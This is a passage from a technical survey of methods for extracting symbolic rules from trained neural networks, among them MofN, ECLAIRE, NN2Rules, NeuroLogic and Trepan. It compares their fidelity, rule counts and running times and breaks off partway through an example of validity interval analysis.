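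All of these fidelity figures come from examples used to train the networks. MofN also used those examples to choose which clusters to delete and to retrain the biases. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often the rules would match the networks on new DNA.

### What the promoter rules look like

To show what the extracted rules looked like, Towell and Shavlik trained a promoter network on all 106 examples. MofN reduced the network's roughly 3,000 links to nine rules: one for promoter, four for minus10 and four for minus35. Towell and Shavlik admitted that the rules were "somewhat murky".

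One of the minus10 rules requires at least two of

- C at position −12
- A at position −11
- T at position −7

and none of

- A or G at −12
- C, G or T at −11
- C or G at −7.

The second list allows only A at −11, which satisfies one of the conditions in the first list. One more condition must be met, so the letters at −12 and −7 can be C and T, C and A, or T and T, respectively. One of the experts' original rules accepted only the last combination, with T at −12, A at −11 and T at −7, while the extracted rule accepts all three.

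Five of the nine rules are weighted sums. One minus10 rule, for example, gives four letters a weight of 3.0 each and two others 1.8 each, and requires a total above 10. The first four letters together give 12, which is enough, but any three of them give only 9, so at least one of the other two must also be present. Some of the other sums include negative weights.

SUBSET's promoter rules show the same patterns less clearly. Towell and Shavlik printed a shortened set, which was right on only 75% of the test examples. Three of its minus35 rules together amount to a 2-of-3 rule over intermediate conditions, and its twelve minus10 rules approximate a 3-of-7 rule.

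The conformation rules were missing from both sets. EITHER had also deleted them, and LINUS seldom used them. Towell and Shavlik therefore concluded that the DNA outside the two binding sites mattered less than biologists had proposed. They presented this as a sign that machine learning can help test biological theories.

The examples may not support such a general conclusion. Norton (1994), in *Learning to Recognize Promoter Sequences in E. Coli by Modeling Uncertainty*, called the standard machine-learning version of the promoter problem "critically flawed". The promoters came from a compilation in which they had already been adjusted to fit the consensus sequence, which lists the most common letter at each position. Norton argued that rules learned from this dataset might describe the consensus sequence but did not describe promoters.

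### How much the network contributed

A simple change to the expert rules also gives high accuracy on promoters without a network. In *On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory*, Ortega removed the conformation requirement and then allowed each remaining binding-site rule to miss a fixed number of its conditions.

| Version of the expert rules | Correct out of 106 | Accuracy |
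|---|---|---|
| Original | 53 | 50.0% |
| Without conformation | 57 | 53.8% |
| Also allowing one miss per rule | 78 | 73.6% |
| Also allowing two misses per rule | 99 | 93.4% |
| Also allowing three misses per rule | 90 | 84.9% |

Ortega found the best setting by looking at all 106 examples, so the 93.4% does not measure accuracy on unseen data. But when a program chose the number of misses using 85 training examples and classified the other 21, it averaged 92.5%. With only ten training examples, it averaged 88.7%. Systems that combined expert rules with learning typically scored around 93%, so on this problem choosing a single number did nearly as well as training a network with thousands of weights.

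Towell and Shavlik proposed two explanations for why MofN outperformed the other programs on promoters. One is that a network can adjust rules in much smaller steps than a program that adds and deletes whole conditions. The other is that M-of-N rules may suit the problem, because a promoter works if enough bonds form between the DNA and the protein, regardless of which ones.

Baffes and Mooney (1993), in *Symbolic Revision of Theories with M-of-N Rules*, tested the second explanation by adding M-of-N rules to an improved version of EITHER. The new program could raise or lower M as well as edit conditions. It was significantly more accurate on promoters than it was without M-of-N rules, and about as accurate as KBANN, although the two studies used different subsets of the data. The revised rules were also slightly smaller than the originals, while KBANN's had grown.

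Together, the two studies suggest that most of MofN's advantage on promoters came from the form of its rules. The studies do not affect the fidelity results, because neither Ortega nor Baffes and Mooney tried to describe a network.

### Why the rules sometimes beat the network

The rules were sometimes more accurate than the network they came from. In the first round of tests, Towell and Shavlik found that MofN's rules were significantly more accurate than the networks on unseen examples from both DNA problems. Towell and colleagues found the rules slightly more accurate for the splice-junction networks with added hidden units. In *Symbolic Knowledge and Neural Networks* (1991), Towell calls the result surprising and reports that it happened often.

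The rule language can't explain why the rules were more accurate than the networks on new examples, because a network can represent any M-of-N rule. Towell and Shavlik blamed overfitting, where a network fits accidental patterns in its training examples that don't hold elsewhere. If many weak links encode such patterns, deleting them makes the classifier more accurate on new examples. Other researchers had already found that removing superfluous links could improve a network's accuracy on unseen data, and MofN removes most such links.

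The best evidence from the DNA experiments came when the researchers changed the training procedure to reduce overfitting. The networks improved on unseen examples, the rules performed about the same as before, and the gap between them was no longer statistically significant on either problem. In the 1993 results, MofN's rules still had a slightly lower error rate than the networks on splice junctions, but this difference could be due to chance.

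Towell and Shavlik also pointed out that accuracy fell less from training to test examples for the rules than for the networks. This is weaker evidence, because SUBSET's rules showed the same small drop but were less accurate on both sets. A classifier too crude to fit the training data closely will also show a small drop.

If overfitting is the right explanation, the most accurate rules are an edited version of the network, because they leave out links that the network used to reach its answers, including its wrong ones.

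### The MONKS tests

Nobody knew the exact rules for the DNA problems, so Towell and Shavlik could not check whether MofN had found them. They therefore used the MONKS problems, an artificial benchmark with 432 possible characters described by six features, such as head shape and jacket color. In the first problem, a character is a monk if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. The second is the "exactly two of six conditions" problem described earlier.

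For each test, the researchers damaged the correct rules and built a KBANN network from the damaged version. They deleted conditions, added unnecessary ones or swapped one kind for the other. In the first problem they also reversed some conditions, and in the second they changed the required number of matches. This gave five damaged sets of rules for the first problem and 15 for the second.

They trained each network on a small share of the 432 cases, extracted rules with both methods, and tested the network and both rule sets on every case. If any of the three made a mistake, they started again with a fresh copy of the network and a slightly larger training set. They averaged the number of training examples that the network and each rule set needed to get all 432 cases right over 25 repetitions.

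In all but one of the versions that Towell and Shavlik plotted, MofN's rules reached a perfect score with fewer examples than the network needed. Whenever the rules were perfect and the network was not, the network had classified all its training examples correctly but made mistakes on other cases. They traced these mistakes to accidental patterns among the network's weak links. This supports the overfitting explanation more directly than the DNA results do, because the researchers could check every possible case. The rules disagreed with the network on the cases it got wrong, so a loss of fidelity can count as a success in a test of whether the method recovers the correct rules.

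MofN recovered the original rules in four of the five versions of the first problem and included some useless conditions in the fifth. On the second problem, it extracted the correct rules in every version it could learn. SUBSET was less predictable. It needed fewer examples than the network on several versions and fewer than MofN on one, but it never found a correct set of rules for one version of the first problem, even though the network learned it reliably from half of the cases.

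These results leave out seven of the 15 damaged versions of the second problem, because the networks could not learn even the training examples. These included versions with just one necessary condition swapped for an unnecessary one, and versions that required exactly four or five matches instead of two. The two extraction methods rarely found the correct rules in these cases either.

For these seven versions of the damaged expert rules, training got stuck at weights that no small change would improve. Towell and Shavlik had expected a network with bad starting rules to behave like an ordinary network, which starts with random weights and no rules. But an ordinary network learned the second problem reliably from 47% of the cases, so these seven versions were worse than no rules.

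## How are rules carried through hidden layers?

The hidden units in a KBANN network start out with names such as minus35, so a reader can make sense of a rule about one of them without tracing it back to the inputs. In an ordinary network, nobody knows in advance what a hidden unit stands for, and its output may be an intermediate value such as 0.5 rather than 0 or 1. Even if the rule "IF hidden unit 4 exceeds 0.6 THEN class A" is correct, a reader can't interpret it without knowing what unit 4 represents.

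To make a rule that refers to a hidden unit readable, an extraction method has to replace the condition on that unit with conditions on the inputs. It also has to turn the unit's continuous output into statements that are true or false.

### Clustering the hidden values

In the mid-1990s Rudy Setiono and Huan Liu developed NeuroRule, a method for networks with one hidden layer. It has four stages:

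1. Prune the network's links until only the important ones remain.
2. Cluster each hidden unit's activations, so that the unit has a few possible values instead of a continuous range.
3. Write one set of rules from the hidden values to the output, and another from the inputs to the hidden values.
4. Substitute the second set into the first, which removes the hidden units from the rules.

Suppose pruning leaves a network with six True/False inputs and two sigmoid hidden units. H₁ receives x₁, x₂ and x₃, each with a weight of 5, and adds a constant of −5. H₂ does the same with x₄, x₅ and x₆. The label is True when H₁ + H₂ is at least 1.25.

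Each hidden unit outputs about 0.007 when none of its inputs are on, exactly 0.5 when one is on, and at least 0.993 when two or three are on. Clustering therefore gives a low, a middle and a high value. The on-or-off assumption requires rounding the middle value to 0 or 1. The rules then give the wrong label for 9 of the 64 possible inputs if 0.5 counts as on, and for 24 if it counts as off.

With three values the rules are exact. The label is True only if one unit is high and the other is at least middle:

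- IF H₁ is high AND H₂ is at least middle THEN True
- IF H₁ is at least middle AND H₂ is high THEN True

H₁ is high if x₁ and x₂ are on, or x₁ and x₃, or x₂ and x₃. It is at least middle if any one of them is on. Each of these statements takes three rules, and so do the matching statements about H₂.

Clustering is exact here because True/False inputs allow each unit only four possible outputs. If the inputs were continuous measurements, a hidden unit could output anything between 0 and 1, and two examples in the same cluster might belong on different sides of the decision boundary.

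### How substitution multiplies rules

Substitution must cover every way of meeting both conditions in a rule. "H₁ is high" has three rules and "H₂ is at least middle" has three, so "IF H₁ is high AND H₂ is at least middle THEN True" becomes 3 × 3 = 9 rules. One of them is "IF x₁ AND x₂ AND x₄ THEN True". The other rule about the hidden units also becomes nine rules, which makes 18 in total.

Any flat rule set for this network needs at least 18 rules, because each of the 18 combinations needs its own rule, as in the 21-input majority vote.

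The layered version has 14 rules, two about the hidden values and 12 that define them. This is only slightly fewer than the flat version has, but the difference grows with the number of inputs. If each hidden unit had ten inputs instead of three, "high" would take 45 rules and "at least middle" would take ten. The flat version would then need 2 × 45 × 10 = 900 rules, while the layered version would need 112.

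The number of rules grows much faster with more hidden layers. Suppose every rule has two conditions and each condition takes three rules to replace. A single rule about the last hidden layer becomes nine rules with four conditions each. A second substitution turns each of those into 3⁴ = 81 rules, for a total of 729 with eight conditions each, and a third produces about 4.8 million. In practice, many of these rules are duplicates or contradict themselves, so a program can delete them, but it may have to generate them first.

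### DeepRED

DeepRED (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) applies substitution to networks with any number of hidden layers. It finds its cut-offs with decision trees instead of clustering, an idea from CRED, a 2001 method for networks with one hidden layer. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) explains how the procedure works backwards from the output.

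DeepRED first trains a tree to predict a class from the activations in the last hidden layer. Each path through the tree is a rule, such as "IF h₃ > 0.6 AND h₈ ≤ 0.2 THEN class A". DeepRED then treats each condition in these rules as a True/False label and trains new trees to predict it from the activations in the layer before. It replaces the conditions with the resulting rules and repeats the process until every condition is about an input.

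The trees are approximations fitted to examples, so the final rules are not guaranteed to match the network, and each additional layer adds another approximation. The substitutions also make DeepRED's running time exponential. REM-D, a later version by Shams and colleagues, saves memory by substituting rules as soon as it extracts them, but its running time is still exponential.

### ECLAIRE

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed ECLAIRE to avoid this growth. Their method goes from each hidden layer to the inputs, skipping the layers in between.

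For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE trains a decision tree to predict the network's answer from that layer's activations. It takes the whole IF part of each rule in this tree, for example "h₃ > 0.6 AND h₈ ≤ 0.2", and marks every training example as "met" or "not met". It then trains another tree to predict this mark from the inputs. Each path in the second tree that ends in "met" becomes a finished rule, with the same class as the rule it came from. ECLAIRE pools the finished rules from all the layers.

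ECLAIRE replaces each IF part as a unit, so the rule counts add instead of multiplying. If one IF part takes 20 input rules to describe and another takes 30, the result is 50 rules.

This can't shorten an inherently long description. An exact flat description of the six-input network would still need 18 rules, whatever method produced them. ECLAIRE keeps its rule sets manageable by approximating. A tree trained on N examples has at most N leaves, so it can produce at most N rules, even if an exact description would take millions.

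The same limit also bounds the running time. Each hidden layer yields at most N rules, and ECLAIRE trains a new tree for each. With C5.0, the tree-building program used in the ECLAIRE experiments, training one tree takes time proportional to N² × m, where m is the largest number of units in any layer, including the inputs. The total for d hidden layers is therefore at most proportional to d × N³ × m. This is polynomial, but doubling the number of examples can multiply the time by eight.

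ECLAIRE's rules also differ from those in a DNF because each one is only a vote for a class. Rules for different classes can apply to the same input, and a majority vote decides between them, so a reader has to count all the rules that apply to predict the answer. An input that meets no rule gets a default label.

### What ECLAIRE's experiments found

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks:

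- XOR is an artificial task with ten numbers between 0 and 1. The label depends only on whether exactly one of the first two rounds to 1.
- MB-ER and MB-HIST use the activity of about 1,000 genes to predict the type of a breast tumor.
- MAGIC and MiniBooNE classify events in particle physics, with 19,020 and 130,065 examples respectively.
- Letters uses 16 measurements of a printed capital letter to identify it.

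The networks had two to five hidden layers of at most 128 units each. Because DeepRED had no up-to-date implementation, the researchers ran a variant that uses C5.0, which they say performs better than the original. They included a pedagogical baseline, a single C5.0 tree trained to predict the network's answers directly from the inputs. Each cell below gives average fidelity on test examples, number of rules and running time.

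| Task | DeepRED variant | ECLAIRE | Pedagogical C5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 88.1%, 9,150 rules, 391 s | 91.4%, 87 rules, 4 s | 53.0%, 1 rule, 0.2 s |
| MB-ER | 92.3%, 4,141 rules, 329 s | 94.7%, 48 rules, 61 s | 93.0%, 22 rules, 21 s |
| MB-HIST | 89.3%, 599 rules, 523 s | 89.4%, 30 rules, 54 s | 89.3%, 13 rules, 17 s |
| MAGIC | 81.0%, 5,143 rules, 708 s | 87.4%, 396 rules, 58 s | 85.4%, 58 rules, 3 s |
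| MiniBooNE | 86.4%, 263 rules, 3,983 s | 94.6%, 1,485 rules, 2,931 s | 94.1%, 151 rules, 87 s |
| Letters | 4.1%, 16,203 rules, 2,849 s | 55.7%, 1,219 rules, 473 s | 60.3%, 468 rules, 5 s |

ECLAIRE was at least as faithful as the DeepRED variant on every task and usually needed far fewer rules. The exception on rule count was MiniBooNE, where most settings of DeepRED and REM-D exceeded the six-hour limit. The researchers therefore prevented the trees from splitting any group smaller than about 3% of the data, which kept the rule sets small but made them less faithful. On Letters, the minimum group size for a split was 30% of the data, and the rules did about as well as random guessing among 26 letters.

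The size of DeepRED's rule sets also varied widely. On XOR, it averaged 9,150 rules with a standard deviation of 16,010, compared with 87 and 16 for ECLAIRE. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this to substitution. Small changes in the training data can produce a very different tree, and multiplying the rules from several trees compounds these differences.

ECLAIRE compares less favorably with the pedagogical tree, a single tree that ignores the hidden layers. On four of the six tasks, the tree came within two percentage points of ECLAIRE's fidelity, and on Letters it did better. It was also faster on every task and used fewer rules. Adding the inputs as an extra layer for ECLAIRE to learn from raised its fidelity on Letters to 64.7%, but this version used 1,842 rules.

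XOR is the only task where using the network's hidden layers has a large benefit. Neither of the two relevant inputs predicts the label by itself, so a tree that considers one input at a time finds no useful first split. The hidden units have already combined the two inputs, so ECLAIRE's trees can split usefully on their activations. ECLAIRE's final rules rarely include the eight irrelevant inputs, whereas many of the rules from DeepRED and REM-D do.

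The fidelity on MB-HIST is hard to interpret because 91.3% of the tumors belong to one type. ECLAIRE's rules identified the type correctly 88.9% of the time, so always guessing the most common type would have been more accurate. All the fidelity figures are probably a little high because the researchers tried several minimum group sizes for each method and reported results for the one that performed best on the test data.

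### NN2Rules

NeuroRule and DeepRED reduce a hidden unit's output to a few values or cut-offs. This discards information from a ReLU unit, which can output any positive number. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) keeps that information by recording a formula for the unit's output alongside each rule.

Their example is a network that judges whether a tomato is ripe from its color (red or yellow) and its size (small, medium or big). Let r be 1 for a red tomato and 0 for a yellow one, and let s be 1 for a medium or big tomato and 0 for a small one. After some simplification, the two hidden units are

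n₁ = max(0, 3r + s − 3)

n₂ = max(0, r + s − 1),

and the network calls the tomato ripe when n₁ + n₂ − 1 is at least 0.

Both units output s if the tomato is red and 0 if it is yellow. NN2Rules stores these facts as pairs of a rule and a formula, such as "IF red, n₁ = s". Combining the pairs gives the output's weighted sum as 2s − 1 for red tomatoes and −1 for yellow ones. The sum is at least 0 only when the tomato is red and s is 1, so the network is equivalent to "red AND (medium OR big)".

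The same steps work for any number of layers. When a rule fixes which units in one layer are on, each unit in the next layer receives a weighted sum of linear formulas, which is also linear. NN2Rules finds the combinations of input values that make this sum positive and adds them to the rule. The unit outputs 0 for all other combinations. NN2Rules rounds nothing and needs no training examples, so the final rules give the same answer as the network on every permitted input.

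Combining the rule lists of several units could still cause a combinatorial explosion. If ten hidden units had 20 rules each, there would be 20¹⁰ ways to choose one rule from each. NN2Rules avoids this by making every rule list the features in the same order, without skipping any. Two rules are then compatible only if one is the beginning of the other. For example, "red" and "red, small" combine into "red, small", while "yellow" and "red, small" are contradictory. Two lists of n rules therefore produce at most 2n combinations instead of n².

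The fixed order causes a problem that Lal and Mithal call fragmentation. If color comes first, the program can't write one rule for all small tomatoes. It has to write separate rules for "red, small" and "yellow, small", and more features before size would create more fragments.

### When NN2Rules is exact

The guarantee depends on conditions that many networks don't meet. Every input feature must be categorical, with one input unit per possible value and exactly one unit on. Measurements must be sorted into ranges first, so the rules describe a network that receives only the ranges. The network must also have a single True/False output. Lal and Mithal allow both sigmoid and ReLU hidden units, but they treat sigmoids as approximately constant within each rule, so the strict guarantee applies to ReLU networks.

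In principle the network can be any size, but there can be as many rules as possible inputs. Twenty features with four values each give over a trillion possible inputs. Lal and Mithal tested networks with hidden layers of six and three units on four datasets with six to nine features each. They did not report running times.

| Dataset | Possible inputs | Rules for a positive answer | Rules that apply to a training example |
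|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 |
| Nursery | 12,960 | 280 | 242 |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 |

The full rule sets have 100% fidelity by construction. All four datasets have few enough possible inputs that a computer could run the network on every one, so the rules' main advantage is a shorter description. But 12,802 rules are too many to read. Adult Income has only 1,793 distinct positive cases in its training data, so a list of those cases would be about a seventh as long, although it would not cover other inputs.

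Lal and Mithal therefore also tested a shortened version that keeps only the rules that apply to at least one training example. They compared it with a simplified form of Trepan, which trains a decision tree on the network's outputs for the training examples.

| Dataset | Fidelity of the shortened rules | Same, on the network's errors | Fidelity of simplified Trepan | Same, on the network's errors |
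|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 99.2% | 98.2% | 94.9% | 85.5% |
| Contraception | 95.9% | 93.3% | 93.6% | 90.4% |
| Nursery | 98.5% | 53.1% | 98.4% | 87.5% |
| Cars | 94.5% | 53.8% | 95.1% | 38.5% |

They conclude that users can safely prune the rules to make them easier to understand, but the results for Nursery don't support this if the goal is to explain mistakes. Removing 38 of the 280 rules left an overall fidelity of 98.5%, but the shortened set reproduced only about half of the network's errors, fewer than the simplified Trepan did. As with MofN on the DNA problems, the overall score doesn't show this. The percentages for Cars are consistent with 7 and 5 errors out of 13, too few for a reliable comparison.

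### NeuroLogic

*NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) chooses one layer and writes rules about its units, which avoids layer-by-layer substitution. The method first appeared in January 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICLR lists the paper for 2026.

The conditions in these rules, called hidden predicates, have the form "this unit's activation is at least t". NeuroLogic chooses t for a class using a score called purity, which is the share of the class's examples at or above t plus the share of all other examples below it. If a unit reaches t on 90% of sad tweets and stays below it on 80% of other tweets, its purity is 1.7. A threshold that separates the class perfectly scores 2, while one so low that every example reaches it scores 1 and is useless.

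NeuroLogic keeps the units with the highest purity for each class and records which of their predicates are True for each example of the class. Every distinct pattern becomes an AND, and the class's rule is the OR of these ANDs. Geng and colleagues give an example with four predicates in which three patterns occur:

(p₁ AND p₂ AND p₃ AND p₄) OR (p₁ AND p₂ AND p₃ AND NOT p₄) OR (p₁ AND p₂ AND NOT p₃ AND p₄).

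This is equivalent to "p₁ AND p₂ AND (p₃ OR p₄)". Patterns like these also include details that don't affect the class, so NeuroLogic uses a decision tree to find a shorter rule set.

A separate step, which Geng and colleagues call grounding, relates each predicate to the inputs. For tables of measurements, a program can learn a decision tree or a formula that predicts when the predicate is True. This links the chosen layer directly to the inputs, however many layers lie between them.

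On the four smaller tasks from the ECLAIRE study, Geng and colleagues applied NeuroLogic to the last hidden layer of fully connected networks and grounded the predicates with C5.0. They compared NeuroLogic with ECLAIRE and with CGXplain, a 2023 method by Hemker, Shams and Jamnik. The table cells again give fidelity, average number of rules and running time.

| Task | ECLAIRE | CGXplain | NeuroLogic |
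|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 91.4%, 87 rules, 6 s | 92.4%, 3.6 rules, 9 s | 90.3%, 10.8 rules, 1 s |
| MB-ER | 94.7%, 48 rules, 124 s | 94.7%, 5.9 rules, 463 s | 92.7%, 5.8 rules, 6 s |
| MB-HIST | 89.4%, 30 rules, 175 s | 89.1%, 5.2 rules, 285 s | 92.0%, 3.6 rules, 2 s |
| MAGIC | 87.4%, 392 rules, 240 s | 91.5%, 7.4 rules, 45 s | 90.8%, 6.0 rules, 17 s |

NeuroLogic was the fastest of the three on every task, but CGXplain was more faithful on three of the four. ECLAIRE's average fidelity matches the 2021 results to the decimal on all four tasks, which suggests that Geng and colleagues may have reused those figures. If so, the methods were applied to different trained networks, and small differences in fidelity mean little.

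Geng and colleagues also report that NeuroLogic's rules are much shorter, but the numbers don't seem comparable. They give ECLAIRE's average rule length on XOR as 263 conditions. The 2021 study reported 87 rules with an average of 3.03 conditions each, which multiply to about 263, so 263 appears to be the total for the whole rule set. NeuroLogic's 6.8 can't be a total, because its 10.8 rules each need at least one condition. If 6.8 is the average per rule, NeuroLogic's rules on XOR are more than twice as long as ECLAIRE's.

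### Rules for a Transformer

The larger test used DistilBERT, a language model with six layers and about 66 million weights. DistilBERT is a Transformer, the type of network behind most modern language models. Geng and colleagues used a version trained to classify tweets as angry, joyful, optimistic or sad. NeuroLogic makes no assumptions about how one layer feeds the next, so in principle it also suits convolutional networks. However, these experiments cover only fully connected networks and this one Transformer.

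They extracted a separate set of rules from each layer, starting with 15 predicates per class. The table shows how often each set gave the correct emotion. The network itself was right 80.59% of the time.

| Layer | Accuracy of the rules | Rules for all four emotions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.92% | 240 |
| 2 | 43.70% | 226 |
| 3 | 62.84% | 280 |
| 4 | 66.92% | 245 |
| 5 | 78.89% | 149 |
| 6 | 80.58% | 114 |

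The layer-6 rules almost exactly match the network's accuracy, but this is weak evidence of fidelity, and the rules describe only the top of the network. Their conditions refer to units in the last Transformer layer, where the average purity is about 1.8 and single units already separate the emotions well. The rules leave out how the lower layers turn a tweet's words into those activations. Rules about layer 1 have to account for five more layers of processing, and they are right less than half as often as the layer-6 rules.

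To connect the predicates to words, Geng and colleagues masked one word at a time and checked whether a predicate that had been True became False. If it did, they recorded the word and its position, such as near the end of the sentence or after the verb. For the leading sadness rule in layers 1 and 2, most of the words were common ones such as "the", "I" and "of". In layer 6, the words were ones like "sad", "lost", "depression" and "nightmare".

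A list of such words shows what can affect a predicate, but it doesn't specify when the predicate is True. Some entries also rest on very little evidence. For one of the strongest joy units in layer 6, the two listed words are "laughter", which switched the predicate off in two cases, and "hilarious", which did so in one.

NeuroLogic's word-based rules for sadness had an F1 score of 0.499, compared with 0.297 for EmoLex, a general-purpose dictionary of emotional words. Despite the near-match in accuracy, the rules were far from a complete description of how the model recognizes a sad tweet.

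## How can a rule be tested against its network?

Suppose a method extracts the rule "IF x₁ AND NOT x₂ THEN True" from a network with 40 True/False inputs. The rule covers about 275 billion input combinations, too many to run through the network one by one, but a random sample of 1,000 is easy to run. If the network outputs True for the whole sample, there is 95% confidence that the rule is wrong for less than 0.3% of the combinations it covers. That still leaves room for more than 800 million exceptions.

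The alternative is to use the network's weights to reason at once about all the inputs the rule covers. When this works, it proves that the rule has no exceptions.

A test on too few inputs can accept a wrong rule. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) describes Saito and Nakano's 1988 method, which ran the network only twice for each rule. In the first run, only the inputs that the rule required to be on were on. In the second, the inputs that the rule required to be off were on as well. The method accepted the rule if the network gave the rule's class in the first run but not in the second. Suppose a network's label is True only when x₁ is on and x₂, x₃ and x₄ are all off. The rule "IF x₁ AND NOT x₂ AND NOT x₃ THEN True" passes the test because x₄ is off in both runs, but the rule is wrong whenever x₄ is on.

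### Learning from the network's answers

Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, treated rule extraction as a learning problem instead of a search through possible rules. A learning program usually has a fixed set of labeled examples, but here the trained network can label any number of new ones. Their method could produce M-of-N rules as well as rules that use only AND, and it was more efficient than conventional searches in their experiments.

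The 1994 method tested a rule by checking whether all the inputs in a region belong to one class. Craven notes that this is easy for a single unit but harder for a network with hidden layers. Trepan, the program that followed, only requires the network's label for one complete input at a time, which is simpler and takes less computation to obtain.

Trepan starts by replacing the correct labels of the training examples with the network's own labels. It then grows a decision tree, always expanding the node with the highest value of

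reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the tree's estimated agreement with the network on those inputs. A node with a reach of 40% and a fidelity of 95% scores 0.02. A node with a reach of only 10% but a fidelity of 70% scores 0.03, so Trepan expands it first.

An ordinary tree-building program has less data at each node as the tree gets deeper. If only 20 training examples reach a node, it has to choose the next test using those 20. Trepan can generate another 980 inputs that satisfy every test on the path to the node, have the network label them, and choose the next test using all 1,000.

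The tests can be M-of-N conditions. Trepan finds the best test on a single feature and then tries adding conditions to it, either keeping M the same or raising it by one. For example, it can change 2-of-{a, b} to 2-of-{a, b, c} or 3-of-{a, b, c}. It doesn't use the same feature in two such tests on one path, because finding an input that satisfies several overlapping tests can be a hard problem.

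Trepan turns a node into a leaf, which assigns a class, once it has enough evidence that nearly all inputs reaching the node have the same label. The published experiments required 95% confidence that at least 95% of those inputs did. By the formula in Craven's thesis, about 52 labels are enough if they all agree. A leaf can therefore pass the test and still be wrong for almost one in 20 of the inputs that reach it.

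### How closely Trepan's trees matched

Craven and Shavlik tested Trepan on four tasks, using networks with at most one hidden layer of up to 40 units:

- diagnosing heart disease from 13 features (303 patients)
- recognizing promoters in DNA from 57 features (468 examples, a larger and harder dataset than the one with 106)
- recognizing stretches of DNA that code for proteins from 64 features (20,000 examples)
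- predicting the party of members of the US Congress from 15 votes (435 members)

They limited Trepan to 15 internal nodes, where a tree applies its tests. For comparison, they trained trees directly on the correct labels with C4.5 and with ID2-of-3, a similar program that uses M-of-N tests. The percentages below come from test examples.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Trepan fidelity | Network errors repeated by Trepan |
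|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 90% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 40% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 90.9% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 58% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 87.8% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 83% |

Trepan's trees were more accurate than the directly trained trees on every task, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoters task. A network can therefore be useful even to someone who only wants an accurate tree.

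The last column is calculated from the other figures, which works because each task has two classes. On promoters, the network was wrong on 9.4% of the examples and the tree on 12.4%. If they had never made the same mistake, they would have disagreed on 21.8%, but they disagreed on only 14.3%. Each shared mistake reduces the disagreement by two examples, so they shared mistakes on 3.75% of all examples, or about 40% of the network's errors.

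The trees for heart disease and voting are fairly good guides to the network's mistakes, but the promoter trees miss most of those mistakes and the protein-coding trees miss more than 40% of them.

The next table gives the average number of internal nodes in each tree, followed by the number of symbols in its tests.

| Task | C4.5 | ID2-of-3 | Trepan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 17.5 nodes, 17.5 symbols | 15.7 nodes, 48.8 symbols | 11.8 nodes, 20.8 symbols |
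| Promoters | 11.2 nodes, 11.2 symbols | 12.6 nodes, 47.5 symbols | 9.2 nodes, 23.8 symbols |
| Protein coding | 155.0 nodes, 155.0 symbols | 66.0 nodes, 455.3 symbols | 10.0 nodes, 36.0 symbols |
| Voting | 20.1 nodes, 20.1 symbols | 19.2 nodes, 77.3 symbols | 11.2 nodes, 20.8 symbols |

Trepan's trees have few nodes partly because they were capped at 15, a limit that did not apply to the other programs. Trepan's tests are also more complicated than C4.5's, and on promoters its trees contained twice as many symbols.

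Higher fidelity can require a much larger tree. In his thesis, Craven raised the limit to 31 nodes and had Trepan consider at least 10,000 inputs before choosing each test, among other changes. Fidelity on promoters rose from 85.7% to 89.1%, but the average tree grew from 23.8 symbols to 105.5.

M-of-N tests were especially useful on promoters, where a tree with a single M-of-N test was more faithful than much larger trees with only single-feature tests. Trepan's trees were about equally faithful whether it expanded one node or one complete level at a time, but expanding one node at a time gives the user finer control over tree size.

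### Which inputs to sample

Trepan generates inputs by drawing each feature's value according to how common the different values are in the training data. Sampling all possible inputs evenly would produce many combinations of values that rarely or never occur in practice. A small tree can't match a complicated network everywhere, so Trepan is designed to match it where real data is likely to occur.

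Trepan draws each feature separately, so it can generate unrealistic examples. Suppose 10% of the people in a dataset are under ten and 60% have a driver's license. Separate draws would make 6% of the generated people licensed drivers under ten. The network will label them, and the tree may use some of its limited size to describe these labels. Trepan reduces the problem by re-estimating the frequencies at nodes where the remaining training examples look significantly different.

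Craven measured the effect of these choices on the four original tasks and two more: predicting which syllables of English words are stressed, and diagnosing faults on telephone lines. Sampling all possible inputs evenly made the trees considerably less faithful on heart disease, word stress and, most of all, telephone faults. Re-estimating the frequencies within the tree made almost no difference on any task.

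Craven also tried using no generated inputs, only the training examples with the network's labels. The trees were clearly less faithful to the network on heart disease, promoters and word stress, and about the same on protein coding and voting. On telephone faults they were considerably more faithful. Craven attributed this to known dependencies between that dataset's features, which made the generated inputs misleading.

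More generated data helps in favorable cases. Dancey (2008), in *Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks*, reports that on an artificial dataset the later tree-extraction program ExTree achieved higher fidelity and accuracy as the number of generated inputs rose.

The choice of inputs also affects the fidelity score. Suppose a tree's output differs from its network's throughout one region and nowhere else. If the region contains 1% of real cases but half of all possible inputs, the tree's fidelity is 99% on real cases and 50% on inputs sampled evenly from all possible ones. The 99% may no longer apply if the network later processes a different mix of cases.

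Craven tested such a change on a network that controlled elevators in a simulated ten-story building by deciding whether each car should stop or continue. Trepan built a tree with four internal nodes from a period when all the traffic was downward. The tree agreed with the network on 89.4% of decisions in new downward traffic, 90.8% when some people were also going up, and 91.9% with twice as much upward traffic. The change did not reduce agreement in this case, and most disagreements were on decisions where the network rated stopping and continuing almost equally.

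### Proving a rule with intervals

Thrun's validity interval analysis can prove that a rule holds for every input it covers, even if there are infinitely many. The method gives each unit an interval that must contain its output. It then assumes that the rule is wrong and narrows the intervals to exclude impossible values. If the assumption leads to a contradiction, the rule has no exceptions.

The following network has two inputs and two hidden ReLU units:

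h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

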